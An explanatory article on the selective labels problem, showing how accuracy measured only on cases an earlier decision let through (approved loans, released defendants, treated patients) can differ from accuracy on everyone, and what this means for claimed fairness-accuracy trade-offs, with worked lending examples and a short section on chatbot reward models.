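# What accuracy means when a model is trained and tested on filtered outcomes

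## How filtering separates measured accuracy from accuracy on everyone

Selective labels are outcomes that are known only for the cases an earlier decision let through. A bank finds out whether a customer repays a loan only if it makes the loan. A court finds out whether a defendant skips a hearing only if a judge releases the defendant on bail. A model that predicts repayment or missed hearings learns from labelled cases, meaning those with known outcomes, and its developers usually test it on labelled cases too. The accuracy figure then leaves out the people the bank refused or the judge detained, even though the model will be used on people like them.

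Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized the problem for machine learning in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Medical researchers had long known of a closely related problem, verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be wrong when researchers learn the true disease status only of patients whom doctors selected for a definitive follow-up test. Lenders use the term reject inference for methods of estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid.

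Accuracy figures can matter legally. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, give two examples. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, and under US employment law, it matters whether a less discriminatory procedure would have served the employer's legitimate interests. An accuracy figure that covers only selected cases may lead to the wrong conclusion under either law. The usual account of a trade-off between accuracy and fairness, in which treating groups more equally means fewer correct predictions, is also based on this kind of figure.

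### Two accuracies for one model

Suppose a lender deciding on a loan application has recorded features X of the applicant, such as income, existing debts and length of credit history. Let Y* equal 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if the applicant would default, and let Z equal 1 if the lender gets to see that outcome and 0 otherwise. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the dataset contains Y = ZY*. Y is the real outcome for applicants who got the loan and a placeholder 0 for everyone else. Defaults are also recorded as 0, so an analyst needs Z to tell a default from a placeholder.

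Z is close to the lender's decision but not identical. Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues (2021), in *Reject Inference Methods in Credit Scoring*, point out that an accepted applicant may never return the contract, perhaps because of a better offer elsewhere, and that an operator sometimes finances a client whom the score had rejected. The examples below ignore these cases and treat every accepted applicant as a borrower.

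Labelled-case accuracy is the share of correct predictions among cases with Z = 1. Population accuracy is the share of correct predictions among all the cases the model will judge, including those whose outcome nobody recorded. A simple identity connects them:

population accuracy = (share labelled × accuracy on labelled cases) + (share unlabelled × accuracy on unlabelled cases)

The lender knows every term except the last one. Suppose 1,000 people applied and the lender accepted 600. A new model predicts the outcome correctly for 500 of those 600, so its labelled-case accuracy is 83.3%. Without assumptions about the 400 rejected applicants, its population accuracy could be anywhere from 50% (500/1,000), if it would be wrong about all of them, to 90% (900/1,000), if it would be right about all of them. If it would be right about 210 of them, its population accuracy is 71% (710/1,000).

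The gap between 50% and 90% equals the share of applicants the lender turned away, so a bigger dataset from the same lender would not shrink it. Statisticians have general methods for computing such bounds and for narrowing them with assumptions. The gap can be wider for real lenders. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reanalyses the records of a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. A rule that predicts repayment for everyone would be right on 3,831 of those 4,000, a labelled-case accuracy of 95.8%, but its population accuracy could lie anywhere from 39.2% to 98.3%. The paper also examines data from Lending Club, an American loan platform that funded 223,102 of 1,839,397 applications in 2014, leaving about 88% of the outcomes unseen.

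Accuracy on the labelled cases can be higher or lower than accuracy on everyone. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing on accepted clients overstates performance, because the lender accepted the people it judged least risky. This is plausible as a tendency, but the identity above does not require it. If most rejects were obvious defaulters, a model could easily do better on them than on the borderline cases who got loans, and in the worked example the upper end of the range is above 83.3%. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes the average loss over the whole population as "not identified" without further assumptions, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would not determine it.

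Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, define a model's error over the population it will be used on, which may differ from the one that supplied the data. For example, a clinical model may be developed in one hospital and used in another. Complete labels from the first hospital would then not be enough on their own to measure the model's error at the second.

### Why an outcome goes missing

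How much we can learn about unlabelled cases from labelled ones depends on why the labels are missing. Statisticians sort missing data into three kinds, using terms that go back to *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976). *An Overview of Model Based Reject Inference for Credit Scoring* (Feelders, 2003) gives a lending example of each.

Outcomes are missing completely at random if the chance of seeing them doesn't depend on anything about the applicant: P(Z = 1 | X, Y*) = P(Z = 1). Hardly any lender decides by coin toss, but one that did would produce data like this. The accepted applicants would be a random sample of all applicants, and labelled-case accuracy would equal population accuracy apart from sampling error.

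Outcomes are missing at random if, among cases with the same recorded features X, the chance of observing an outcome doesn't depend on what the outcome is: P(Z = 1 | X, Y*) = P(Z = 1 | X). Feelders's example is a lender that computes a score from X and rejects everyone below a cut-off. The name is confusing because a cut-off isn't random. But the lender used only X, so among applicants with the same X, acceptance is unrelated to the outcome.

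Even then the two accuracies can differ, because the applicants the lender picks have a different mix of files from the full pool. Suppose the only recorded feature of the 1,000 applicants is whether their credit history is long or short. The lender prefers long histories but picks at random within each group.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Model is right on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long history | 480 | 24 | 11 in 12 |
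| Short history | 120 | 376 | 1 in 2 |

The model is right on 440 + 60 = 500 of the 600 accepted applicants and 22 + 188 = 210 of the 400 rejected ones. This gives the earlier figures of 83.3% accuracy on the accepted and 71% on all 1,000 applicants, a gap that arises without any hidden information. An analyst who trusted the missing-at-random assumption could recover the 71% by measuring accuracy within each group of borrowers and weighting the groups by their share of all applicants.

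This repair works only if the lender accepted some borrowers of every type. If the lender had refused everyone with a short history, there would be no accepted short-history cases to get the "1 in 2" from. A strict cut-off creates this situation, and Feelders notes that the analyst must then extrapolate into a region with no observed outcomes. He suggests rejecting low scorers with probability 0.95 instead of always, though he adds that this may be a bit expensive. Ulichney and Coston state the same requirement as a formal assumption that every type of case has some chance of receiving a label.

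Outcomes are missing not at random if, among applicants with the same X, the chance that the lender observes an outcome still depends on that outcome: P(Z = 1 | X, Y*) ≠ P(Z = 1 | X). The standard example is a manual override. Suppose 100 applicants have identical files, all above the cut-off. A loan officer phones their employers, learns that 20 of them are about to lose their jobs, and turns those 20 away without recording why. Of the 80 who get loans, 72 repay. Of the 20 turned away, 8 would have repaid. The true repayment rate for applicants with this file is 80%, but the lender's data show 90%. A model trained on these data will predict 90%, and a test on other loans approved by the same officer will appear to confirm it. Reweighting cannot correct the error, because nothing in the file distinguishes the 20 from the 80.

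An override does not always have this effect. Banasik and Crook (2007) explain in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection* that the outcomes are still missing at random if the new model's features include the officer's extra information. The problem arises when that information affects repayment and the new model lacks it. A lender that never overrides its score can have the same problem. Suppose its old scorecard used county court judgments (court orders over unpaid debts) and the new model leaves them out. The lender may then have accepted one applicant and rejected another with identical features in the new model, for a reason that bears on repayment. Kozodoi and colleagues mention new privacy rules as one way that a lender can lose a feature like this. The kind of missingness therefore depends on which features the analyst has.

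The two harder kinds are also easy to confuse. Bücker describes the German bank's missing outcomes as not at random "by construction", since the bank declined the applicants it judged most likely to default. By Feelders's definition, that reason is not sufficient. If the bank judged applicants entirely on characteristics that are still on file, it applied a cut-off on X, and the outcomes are missing at random. They are missing not at random only if something outside the file also influenced the decisions. Ehrhardt and colleagues observe that no test can tell the two kinds apart without outcomes for the people who were not financed, which the bank does not have. Anyone who corrects an accuracy figure for selective labels therefore has to use knowledge of how the decisions were made to argue for one kind or the other.

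### Hidden outcomes and outcomes that never happened

So far, we have assumed that Y* exists for every applicant, though the lender sees it only for some. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) distinguishes this case, where the missing labels exist but are hidden, from one where a label comes into existence only if the applicant is accepted and is undefined for everyone else.

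Disease is the clearest example of a hidden outcome. An untested patient either has the disease or does not, and a later test could in principle show which. Repayment is different because if the bank never made the loan, there is no repayment outcome to discover. Researchers can sometimes use related evidence instead. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) measures the risk of rejected applicants by their later defaults on other products, such as credit cards and car loans, which the researchers could observe whether or not the application succeeded.

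Filtering can hide the outcome for most of the patients in a dataset. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,497 patients treated after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, doctors withdrew or limited life support, or another fatal condition intervened, before anyone could see whether the patient would recover. Three to five experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive with continued treatment. Shen and colleagues treat these estimates as expert belief rather than ground truth. They can check whether a model agrees with the experts, but nobody can check whether the experts were right.

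When a decision prevents an outcome from being observed, a prediction of that outcome has to be judged against a counterfactual, namely what would have happened if the decision had gone the other way. For a loan, that also depends on the terms. *Observing Unobservables* (Karlan and Zinman, 2009) tested this by randomizing 58,000 mail offers to former clients of a South African lender. Each letter offered an interest rate, and borrowers learned their contract's actual rate only after accepting. People who accepted the same offer therefore got different contracts by chance, so differences in their repayment had to come from the contracts and not from who had chosen to borrow. The experiment also varied the rewards for repaying on time. The paper attributes perhaps 13% to 21% of default to moral hazard, meaning that borrowers' effort to repay responded to the terms they faced. This estimate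 is rough, by the paper's own account, and comes from one high-risk market, but it is enough to show that repayment is not a fixed trait of the applicant.

A more exact notation would be Y*(t), the outcome under terms t. *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (2025) moves toward this by treating the loan's amount, duration and instalment rate as the lender's decisions, separate from the applicant's features. In the running example, the claim that the model would be right on 210 of the 400 rejects is incomplete without the terms of the loans they would have received. At a higher interest rate, some applicants who would have repaid would default instead, and the count of 210 would change.

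### Absent labels and wrong labels

A label can also be present but incorrect, which is a separate problem with different remedies. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes the outcome an institution cares about from the proxy it records. Courts, for instance, care about new crimes, but their data may contain re-arrests. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, the labels are systematically wrong for that group, which is label bias. A dataset can have both missing and incorrect labels, since re-arrest is a proxy and is recorded only for defendants whom a judge released.

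Careless coding can turn missing outcomes into wrong labels. Shen and colleagues describe earlier research on cardiac arrest that counted every patient with an unseen outcome as a case of non-recovery. Models trained on such labels largely learn when doctors tended to stop treatment. A lender makes the same mistake if it drops Z from its dataset and reads the placeholder zeros as defaults. Suppose the new model predicts default for 360 of the 400 rejects. Its apparent accuracy rises to 860 out of 1,000, or 86%. If it would really be right on only 210 of the rejects, its population accuracy is 71%, and the extra 15 points measure agreement with the lender's past refusals. Had the outcomes been left missing, the analyst would at least have known that population accuracy was between 50% and 90%, whereas the filled-in zeros produce a single wrong figure with no sign of the error.

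### Why reward models raise the same question

Chatbot developers face these problems with the reward model, which they train on human feedback to score responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual procedure. People compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer replaces the final layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number, then trains the model so that chosen responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce responses that score highly.

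The standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, gives the probability that a person prefers response A to response B as σ(r(A) − r(B)). The function r scores a response to the given prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a score difference of 0 into 50% and a difference of 2 into about 88%. Predictions depend only on these differences, so adding 10 to every score would change no prediction, and a single response has no true score to check against. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends testing a reward model partly by its accuracy on held-out pairs, which are comparisons the developer kept out of training.

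That figure is a labelled-case accuracy. X is now the prompt with its responses, Y* is the preference, and Z records whether anybody expressed it. Feedback from ordinary users comes only from those who chose to give it. If annoyed users tend to close the window without rating anything, their opinions are missing not at random. An opinion that a user formed but kept private is a hidden outcome, but no opinion exists about a response that nobody read.

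The available labels are also less objective than a repayment record. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that reasonable annotators may disagree, and that a labeller may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that a reward model approximates human preferences, not the ground-truth reward, which nobody observes. Feedback from every user on every response would close the gap between accuracy on labelled cases and accuracy on the whole population. But that accuracy would still measure how well the model predicts what people prefer, and people may not always prefer the better response.

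## Theory: what the fairness-accuracy trade-off assumes about labels

The usual argument that fairness reduces accuracy is correct, but it assumes that accuracy means agreement with the true outcomes. Lenders and courts rarely have true outcomes for everyone. When they measure accuracy against recorded outcomes instead, a rule that looks less accurate may match the true outcomes better.

### The trade-off with true labels

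Suppose a lender knew each applicant's true chance of repaying, p. A prediction of repayment would be right with probability p, and a prediction of default with probability 1 − p. The most accurate rule therefore predicts repayment whenever p is above one half. If one kind of mistake costs more than the other, the best cut-off changes but is still the same for everyone. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) proves the equivalent result for bail. If detaining a defendant has a fixed cost c, in units of violent crime prevented, a court does best by detaining exactly those whose risk is at least c.

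A fairness constraint excludes some of the available rules. The most accurate remaining rule cannot be more accurate than the best rule overall, so accuracy stays the same if that best rule was already fair and usually falls otherwise.

For example, suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and the lender approves everyone it expects to repay.

| Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B |
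|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 30 |
| 40% | 0 | 30 |
| 20% | 40 | 40 |

The most accurate rule approves only the applicants in the top row. On average it is right about 163 of the 200 (81.5%), and it approves 60% of group A but 30% of group B. Statistical parity requires equal approval rates. The lender can achieve this with the smallest loss of accuracy by also approving the 30 people in group B who have a 40% chance of repaying. Its chance of being right about each of them drops from 60% to 40%, which lowers its overall accuracy by three percentage points, to 78.5% (157 applicants).

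The new rule has a cut-off of 50% for group A and 40% for group B. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that the best rule under statistical parity generally has a separate cut-off for each group. The same is true if the court must instead detain the same share of harmless defendants in each group (equal false positive rates). *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) derives similar adjustments to the cut-off for several sensitive features at once.

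Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, trace the curve of the smallest possible loss of performance for each required level of fairness. The loss is zero up to the level that the unconstrained rule already achieves, and it never decreases as the requirement gets stricter. Its size depends on how closely the features that predict the outcome also predict group membership. If they predict group membership poorly, even a strict constraint may reduce performance very little.

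The trade-off can also be large. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated it for 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, using data that the news organisation ProPublica had compiled to investigate COMPAS, a commercial risk score for defendants. They compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants. Compared with a single cut-off, statistical parity led to an estimated 9% more violent crime by released defendants, and equal false positive rates led to 7% more. But the single cut-off detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to reoffend violently, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

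These estimates treat arrests for violent crime within two years as violent crimes. The data also leave out defendants who had no such arrest but spent less than two years out of custody. The 9% is therefore based on recorded arrests among people whose outcomes the researchers could observe, not on the true risk used in the theorem.

### How wrong labels can reverse the result

In the example of the 200 loan applicants, suppose the lender estimated the chances in the table from records of past customers, and its software had logged one in three repayments as a default for customers like the 30 in the middle row. Their true chance of repaying is 60%, but the records show 40%.

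The rule that satisfies statistical parity is now more accurate, classifying 163 applicants correctly against 157 for the rule with a single cut-off. A test on labels with the same logging error would still score the single cut-off at 81.5% and the parity rule at 78.5%. The lender could not tell from those records whether satisfying parity lowers accuracy by three points or raises it by three.

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) worked out conditions under which a fairness constraint leads a learner to the best rule for the true outcomes. In their model, a disadvantaged group B makes up a share r of the population, and everyone else is in group A. Each group has its own best classifier. Both classifiers accept the same fraction of their group, and a person's true outcome differs from the classifier's prediction with the same probability η in both groups, so the two groups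 have equal rates of good outcomes.

The data on group A are sound, but two things happen to the data on group B:

- Each person with a good outcome stays in the data with probability β₊, and each person with a bad outcome stays with probability β₋.
- Each remaining good outcome turns into a recorded bad one with probability ν.

Suppose the best classifier would accept 90 members of group B, of whom 60 would repay and 30 would default, so η is 1/3. If only a third of the repayers stay in the data, the learner trains on 20 repayers and 30 defaulters. The rule with the fewest errors on these data rejects everyone in group B.

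An equal-opportunity constraint can prevent this. It requires the rule to accept the same share of people with good outcomes in each group. A learner that rejected everyone in group B would also have to reject everyone in group A, which causes many errors if group A is large. The best classifier still satisfies the constraint on the biased data because good outcomes disappeared at random, regardless of features. It therefore accepts the same share of the good outcomes that remain as it did of the original ones.

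Blum and Stangl prove that the constrained learner finds the best classifier if two inequalities hold:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0

If the first inequality fails, rejecting everyone looks better on the biased data, and if the second fails, accepting everyone looks better. In the example, if group B is a quarter of the population and all its defaulters stay in the data, the two expressions are about 0.22 and 0.39, so the constraint works. When group B is at most a third of the population and η is below 1/4, the inequalities hold for any amount of filtering and mislabelling, as long as some cases of each kind remain.

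Other remedies work in fewer situations. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. Reweighting gives good outcomes in group B more weight, until they make up the same share of group B as good outcomes do of group A.

| Can it recover the best classifier? | Good outcomes missing | Good outcomes mislabelled | Both problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes, if the inequalities hold | Yes, if the inequalities hold | Yes, if the inequalities hold |
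| Equalized odds | Yes, under the same conditions | No | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |

Equalized odds fails on the mislabelled data because some people in group B who repaid are recorded as defaulters. The best classifier correctly accepts them, but the data count them as false positives, which raises its measured false positive rate for group B.

Statistical parity fails when good outcomes are missing. In Blum and Stangl's example, the best classifier accepts half of each group, but only a third of the group B cases left after filtering, so it appears to break the constraint. They report similar limitations when labels are wrong. This does not seem right for mislabelling alone, since changing a label removes nobody from the data and the classifier still accepts equal shares of both groups. A lender could avoid the problem with missing cases by checking approval rates on all its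 applications instead of only the approved ones.

### Fair on accepted cases, unfair on all applicants

In Blum and Stangl's model, a person's chance of dropping out of the data depends on group and outcome but not on any other feature. They describe this as related to selective labels, but most lenders consider other features. Lenders tend to accept people with strong files, so a classifier that satisfies equal opportunity on accepted applicants may not satisfy it on all applicants.

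Suppose 100 people in each group would repay a loan. The lender held group B to a higher standard in the past, so it accepted 80 of the repayers in group A and only 40 in group B. A new model approves 90% of the accepted repayers in each group, so it passes an equal-opportunity test. The repayers the lender rejected have weaker credit files, and the model would approve only 30% of them.

| People who would repay | Group A | Group B |
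|---|---|---|
| Accepted in the past, and approved by the model | 72 of 80 | 36 of 40 |
| Rejected in the past, and approved by the model | 6 of 20 | 18 of 60 |
| All | 78 of 100 | 54 of 100 |

The gap among all repayers is 24 percentage points, but there is no gap in the lender's data. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) calls this residual unfairness and proves that, under certain conditions, a model adjusted to be fair on the filtered data will still disadvantage the group that the earlier policy disadvantaged. Its main application is the New York police's stop-and-frisk practice.

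The labels in this example are all correct, but 80 of the 200 are missing. The literature does not always distinguish missing labels from wrong ones. For instance, *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (Pombal, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) treats selective labels as one way label bias can arise in bank account applications. That is right only if the bank records rejected applications as fraud.

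*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) uses experiments to compare the effect of wrong labels with that of including too few people from the disadvantaged group. Wrong labels harmed fairness considerably more, and even flipping a fifth of the group's positive labels had a sizable effect. This does not show that selective labels are a smaller problem than wrong ones, because a dataset with fewer people from one group can still be representative of that group, whereas a lender's approved borrowers are usually not representative of its applicants.

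### Testing against the labels that should have been there

Few datasets contain both the recorded label and the true one, so researchers have mostly had to create the errors themselves. In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) simulated some datasets in which the true labels were unrelated to group membership. They also took the COMPAS data, treated recorded reoffending as the true label, and added errors to it. Because recorded reoffending differs between groups in these data, they made one version of the test set with cases removed to equalize the rates.

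They compared an ordinary classifier, three that enforced fairness in different ways, one trained on the true labels, and one that guessed at random. They measured fairness as the ratio of the two groups' selection rates. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of selected cases that are truly positive) and recall (the share of positive cases that the model selects). They ran each test on ten generated datasets or ten random splits of the COMPAS data.

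When Wick and colleagues tested on the corrupted labels, the fairer classifiers sometimes scored worse than the ordinary one, as the usual account predicts. On the true labels, the fairer classifiers scored better, and their lead grew as the researchers corrupted more labels. The differences can be small. In an illustration with the corruption parameter at 25%, the axes showing both patterns cover only about 0.06 of F1 score.

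The result also depends on the groups having equal true outcome rates. In the version of the COMPAS data where reoffending rates differed, enforcing fairness reduced accuracy on the true labels when label corruption was low, and improved it only when corruption was high enough. Wick and colleagues accept that earlier proofs of a trade-off are correct under their own assumptions, and leave practitioners to judge which assumptions fit a given case.

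A further experiment kept label bias at 20% and made good outcomes rarer for the protected group in the training data. Two of the fair classifiers overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. The third, which Wick and colleagues designed, stayed almost perfectly fair. It learned from labelled cases but enforced equal selection rates on a separate set of unlabelled ones. A lender could similarly use the files of rejected applicants. But a NeurIPS reviewer of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) objected that the method assumes the unlabelled data are fair, and a pool of applicants may not be if some people never apply because they expect a refusal. The NeurIPS decision to accept the paper also described the experimental validation as lacking.

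Later work answers part of that criticism. *ABCFair* (2024) tests fairness methods on a dataset about school performance that has both biased and unbiased labels. Models trained on the biased labels showed the usual trade-off when tested on biased labels, but when they were tested on the unbiased labels, accuracy rose with fairness. The methods that had looked best on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so a developer who relied on the biased labels to choose a method would have chosen badly. These results come from one dataset, though, and it has unbiased labels for everyone, which a lender doesn't have.

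Researchers also disagree about which methods fix which problem. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examines the results of Wick and colleagues and concludes that reweighting corrects for selection bias but not for label bias. In Blum and Stangl's model, however, reweighting does recover the best classifier from mislabelled data. Their model assumes that errors occur at random in a fixed share of one group's good outcomes, and the result may not hold for other kinds of error.

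Wrong labels can distort the measurement of fairness too. Equal opportunity, unlike statistical parity, can't be measured without labels, because someone has to know who the true positives are. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) gives an example from models that mark which pixels of an image belong to an object, scored by how well the model's outline overlaps with the labelled one. On one dataset of faces, the researchers increased the label corruption from 50% to 75%. The gap between groups on the corrupted labels shrank from 11.4% to 10.0%, so a developer with only those labels would have concluded that the model was becoming fairer. Measured on clean labels, the gap grew from 5.5% to 17.0%.

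### Correct labels but less informative features

In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) assume that the labels are right and look for the source of the trade-off in the features. One group's features may be noisier, for example because its members have had fewer opportunities to show what they can do.

In their example, unqualified candidates in the privileged group score 0 on an exam on average, and qualified ones score 4. In the unprivileged group the averages are 1 and 4, so the exam separates the two kinds of candidate less well. Within each group, the scores of each kind of candidate are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and half of each group is qualified. The most accurate pass marks are the midpoints, 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the unprivileged group. With these pass marks, 2.3% of qualified candidates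 in the privileged group fail, compared with 6.7% in the unprivileged group.

An examiner who wants equal opportunity can lower the unprivileged group's pass mark to 2. In each group, 2.3% of qualified candidates then fail, but 15.9% of unqualified candidates in the unprivileged group pass. Accuracy in that group falls from 93.3% to 90.9%.

Dutta and colleagues prove that an "ideal" distribution of features always exists for which the fair rule is also the most accurate. In this example, if unqualified candidates in the unprivileged group also averaged 0, the best pass mark would be 2 and accuracy would be 97.7%. They conclude that developers should measure accuracy against ideal data rather than data that reflect past disadvantage.

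This conclusion is harder to accept than the argument against wrong labels. Because the labels are correct, the fair rule does misjudge more of the candidates who take the exam today, given their actual scores. The 97.7% figure applies to a hypothetical population. As Dutta and colleagues acknowledge, the ideal distribution is also not unique, so without further assumptions an analyst has some freedom to choose the standard of accuracy.

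Their more practical suggestion is to collect better information. A new feature makes the two kinds of candidate easier to separate if and only if it adds information about the outcome that the existing features lack. In the example, a second test on which the averages are 1 and 2 would raise the fair rule's accuracy in the unprivileged group from 90.9% to 92.7%.

### Why more features can make predictions worse

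More information does not always help if the label is a proxy, though it is common practice to give a model every feature available. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) studies models that predict arrests when the court cares about crimes.

Two people may have the same number of past arrests when only one of them lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because police there catch a larger share of offenders. He or she is therefore less likely to commit another crime but may still be more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to a model trained on arrests will make it better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crimes.

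The general result compares a model that uses features X with one that also uses an additional feature. Both learn to predict the proxy as well as possible. Let Ŷ be the prediction of the larger model and Y* the true outcome. Then, measuring error as the average squared difference from Y*:

error with the feature − error without it ≥ −2 × E[Cov(Ŷ, Y* | X)]

If, among people with the same X, those with higher scores from the larger model tend to have lower true risk, the covariance is negative and the right-hand side is positive, so the larger model is certain to be worse. The test is simpler when the prediction is linear in the new feature. In that case, the feature should be left out if its correlations with the proxy and with the true outcome, among people with the same X, have opposite signs.

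Only the correlation with the proxy can be measured from the data. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county but had to simulate the crimes. Leaving out location improved predictions if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest record, but including it was better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Researchers cannot determine from the arrest data which is true.

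Their medical example is more convincing because it includes a measure of the true outcome. Some US health systems have chosen patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs, although the purpose is to find those with the greatest need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained one model to predict costs from 150 features and another to predict them from the 128 left after removing demographics and past spending. They measured need by whether a patient had at least three chronic diseases the following year. At every programme size, the model with fewer features selected more high-need patients. It also selected more Black patients. The data were a synthetic version of real records, released in that form to protect patients' privacy.

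A developer who tested these models on costs would expect the smaller one to do worse and might describe the difference as accuracy lost in order to enroll more Black patients. When tested on need, however, the smaller model was no less accurate. This does not justify dropping features in general, because additional features generally improve predictions of both the proxy and the true outcome if the two differ only by independent random noise.

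### When the measured trade-off is small

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) raised a different objection in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They trained models to choose whom to help in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety programmes with limited resources. When they adjusted the selection to reduce disparities between groups, accuracy hardly changed.

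This is compatible with the theorem, under which a binding constraint cannot raise accuracy but need not lower it by much. In the loan example, each additional approval reduced accuracy only slightly because those applicants had a 40% chance of repaying, close to the cut-off of 50%. Rejecting people in group A with a 90% chance would have reduced it four times as much per person. A programme with many candidates near its cut-off can often change the mix of groups by swapping people with similar risks.

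The finding does not require the recorded labels to be biased, but Rodolfa and colleagues used those labels to measure both accuracy and disparities. The reliability of such records varies by setting. A school can usually see which pupils drop out, whereas a housing department mostly learns of violations in the buildings its inspectors visit. If inspectors chose those buildings because they looked risky, a trade-off that is small among them could be larger, or could become a gain, across all the city's buildings.

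## Theory: what can be proved about accuracy and fairness without the missing labels

A lender that never learns how its rejected applicants would have repaid can still calculate the lowest and highest accuracy a rule could have, given the lender's data. Sometimes it can also prove that one rule is more accurate than another without knowing the accuracy of either. Neither result depends on why the outcomes are missing. A lender willing to make assumptions about why they are missing can prove more, but those conclusions may be wrong if the assumptions are.

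### Worst-case bounds for two groups

In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, the range of possible accuracies was as wide as the unlabelled share, so the range can be much wider for one group than for another. Suppose a rule is correct for 85% of labelled cases in each of two groups, but the lender has outcomes for 80% of group A and only 40% of group B.

| | Share labelled | Labelled-case accuracy | Lowest population accuracy | Highest population accuracy |
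|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 85% | 68% | 88% |
| Group B | 40% | 85% | 34% | 94% |

On the labelled cases, the rule is equally accurate for both groups. Among all applicants, its accuracy for group A minus its accuracy for group B could be anything from −26 points (68 − 94) to +54 points (88 − 34). The missing outcomes in the two groups belong to different people, so the worst case for one group can occur together with the best case for the other. The range is therefore 80 points wide, the sum of the two unlabelled shares.

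Economists often call these Manski bounds, after Charles Manski, who studied what can be learned from selectively observed data. The bounds are sharp, meaning that every value inside them is consistent with the data, so narrowing them requires more information or an assumption. A lender that has been stricter with group B knows less about how well its rule works for that group.

Statistical parity does not have this problem, because the lender can count the rule's approvals across all applications on file, including those the lender rejected.

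### A frontier with three coordinates

Liu and colleagues use this contrast to ask whether a lender could improve its current rule. They describe each rule by its error rate in group A, its error rate in group B, and the absolute difference between the two groups' approval rates. One rule dominates another if none of these three numbers is higher for it and at least one is lower. The fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of results that no available rule dominates. The available rules can use any recorded feature but not group membership itself.

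Each group's error rate is counted separately, so a rule cannot dominate another by making large gains in the bigger group at the expense of the smaller one. A policymaker who cared only about error rates would choose from the accuracy frontier, where one group's error rate can fall only if the other's rises. Liu and colleagues prove that when the set of attainable results has no kinks, the two frontiers coincide only if every rule on the accuracy frontier already approves both groups at the same rate. Otherwise the usual trade-off exists, and someone who values parity may reasonably choose a rule that is less accurate for both groups than another available rule.

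With selective labels, the lender knows the third coordinate of each rule but only a range for the first two. The frontier is also uncertain, because the missing outcomes affect the accuracy of every competing rule. Separate ranges for the rule and the frontier would not be enough, because both depend on the same missing outcomes. Liu and colleagues therefore consider completions, which are possible ways of filling in the missing labels. Each completion determines both the current rule's position and the frontier. They ask whether any completion puts the current rule on the frontier for that completion.

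### The completion that is hardest to beat

There are infinitely many completions, but the lender needs to check only one. This completion sets each missing label to match the current rule's decision, so unlabelled applicants the rule rejects are assumed to default and those it approves are assumed to repay. The current rule is then right about every unlabelled case. Liu and colleagues call this the least favourable completion because it makes finding a better rule hardest.

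One completion is enough because two rules differ in accuracy only on the applicants they treat differently, and for each of those applicants exactly one rule is right. The completion least favourable to an alternative is the one in which every missing label matches the current rule's decision. This holds in every group and for any alternative. An alternative that is more accurate than the current rule under that completion is therefore more accurate under all of them.

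A lender can divide the applicants its current rule rejects into cells of people with the same recorded features. It has outcomes for some of them because an earlier policy approved them. Suppose that in one cell the lender has outcomes for 90% of applicants, and 80% of those repaid. Even if everyone else in the cell would default, 72% of the cell would repay (0.9 × 0.8). The current rule is therefore wrong about at least 72% of these people, and approving them all would be more accurate.

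In another cell, 80% of labelled applicants also repaid, but the lender has labels for only 30% of the cell. The repayment rate for the whole cell could be anywhere from 24%, if everyone else would default, to 94%, if everyone else would repay. The lender cannot prove that rejecting these people is a mistake, even though the labelled applicants repaid at the same rate as in the first cell.

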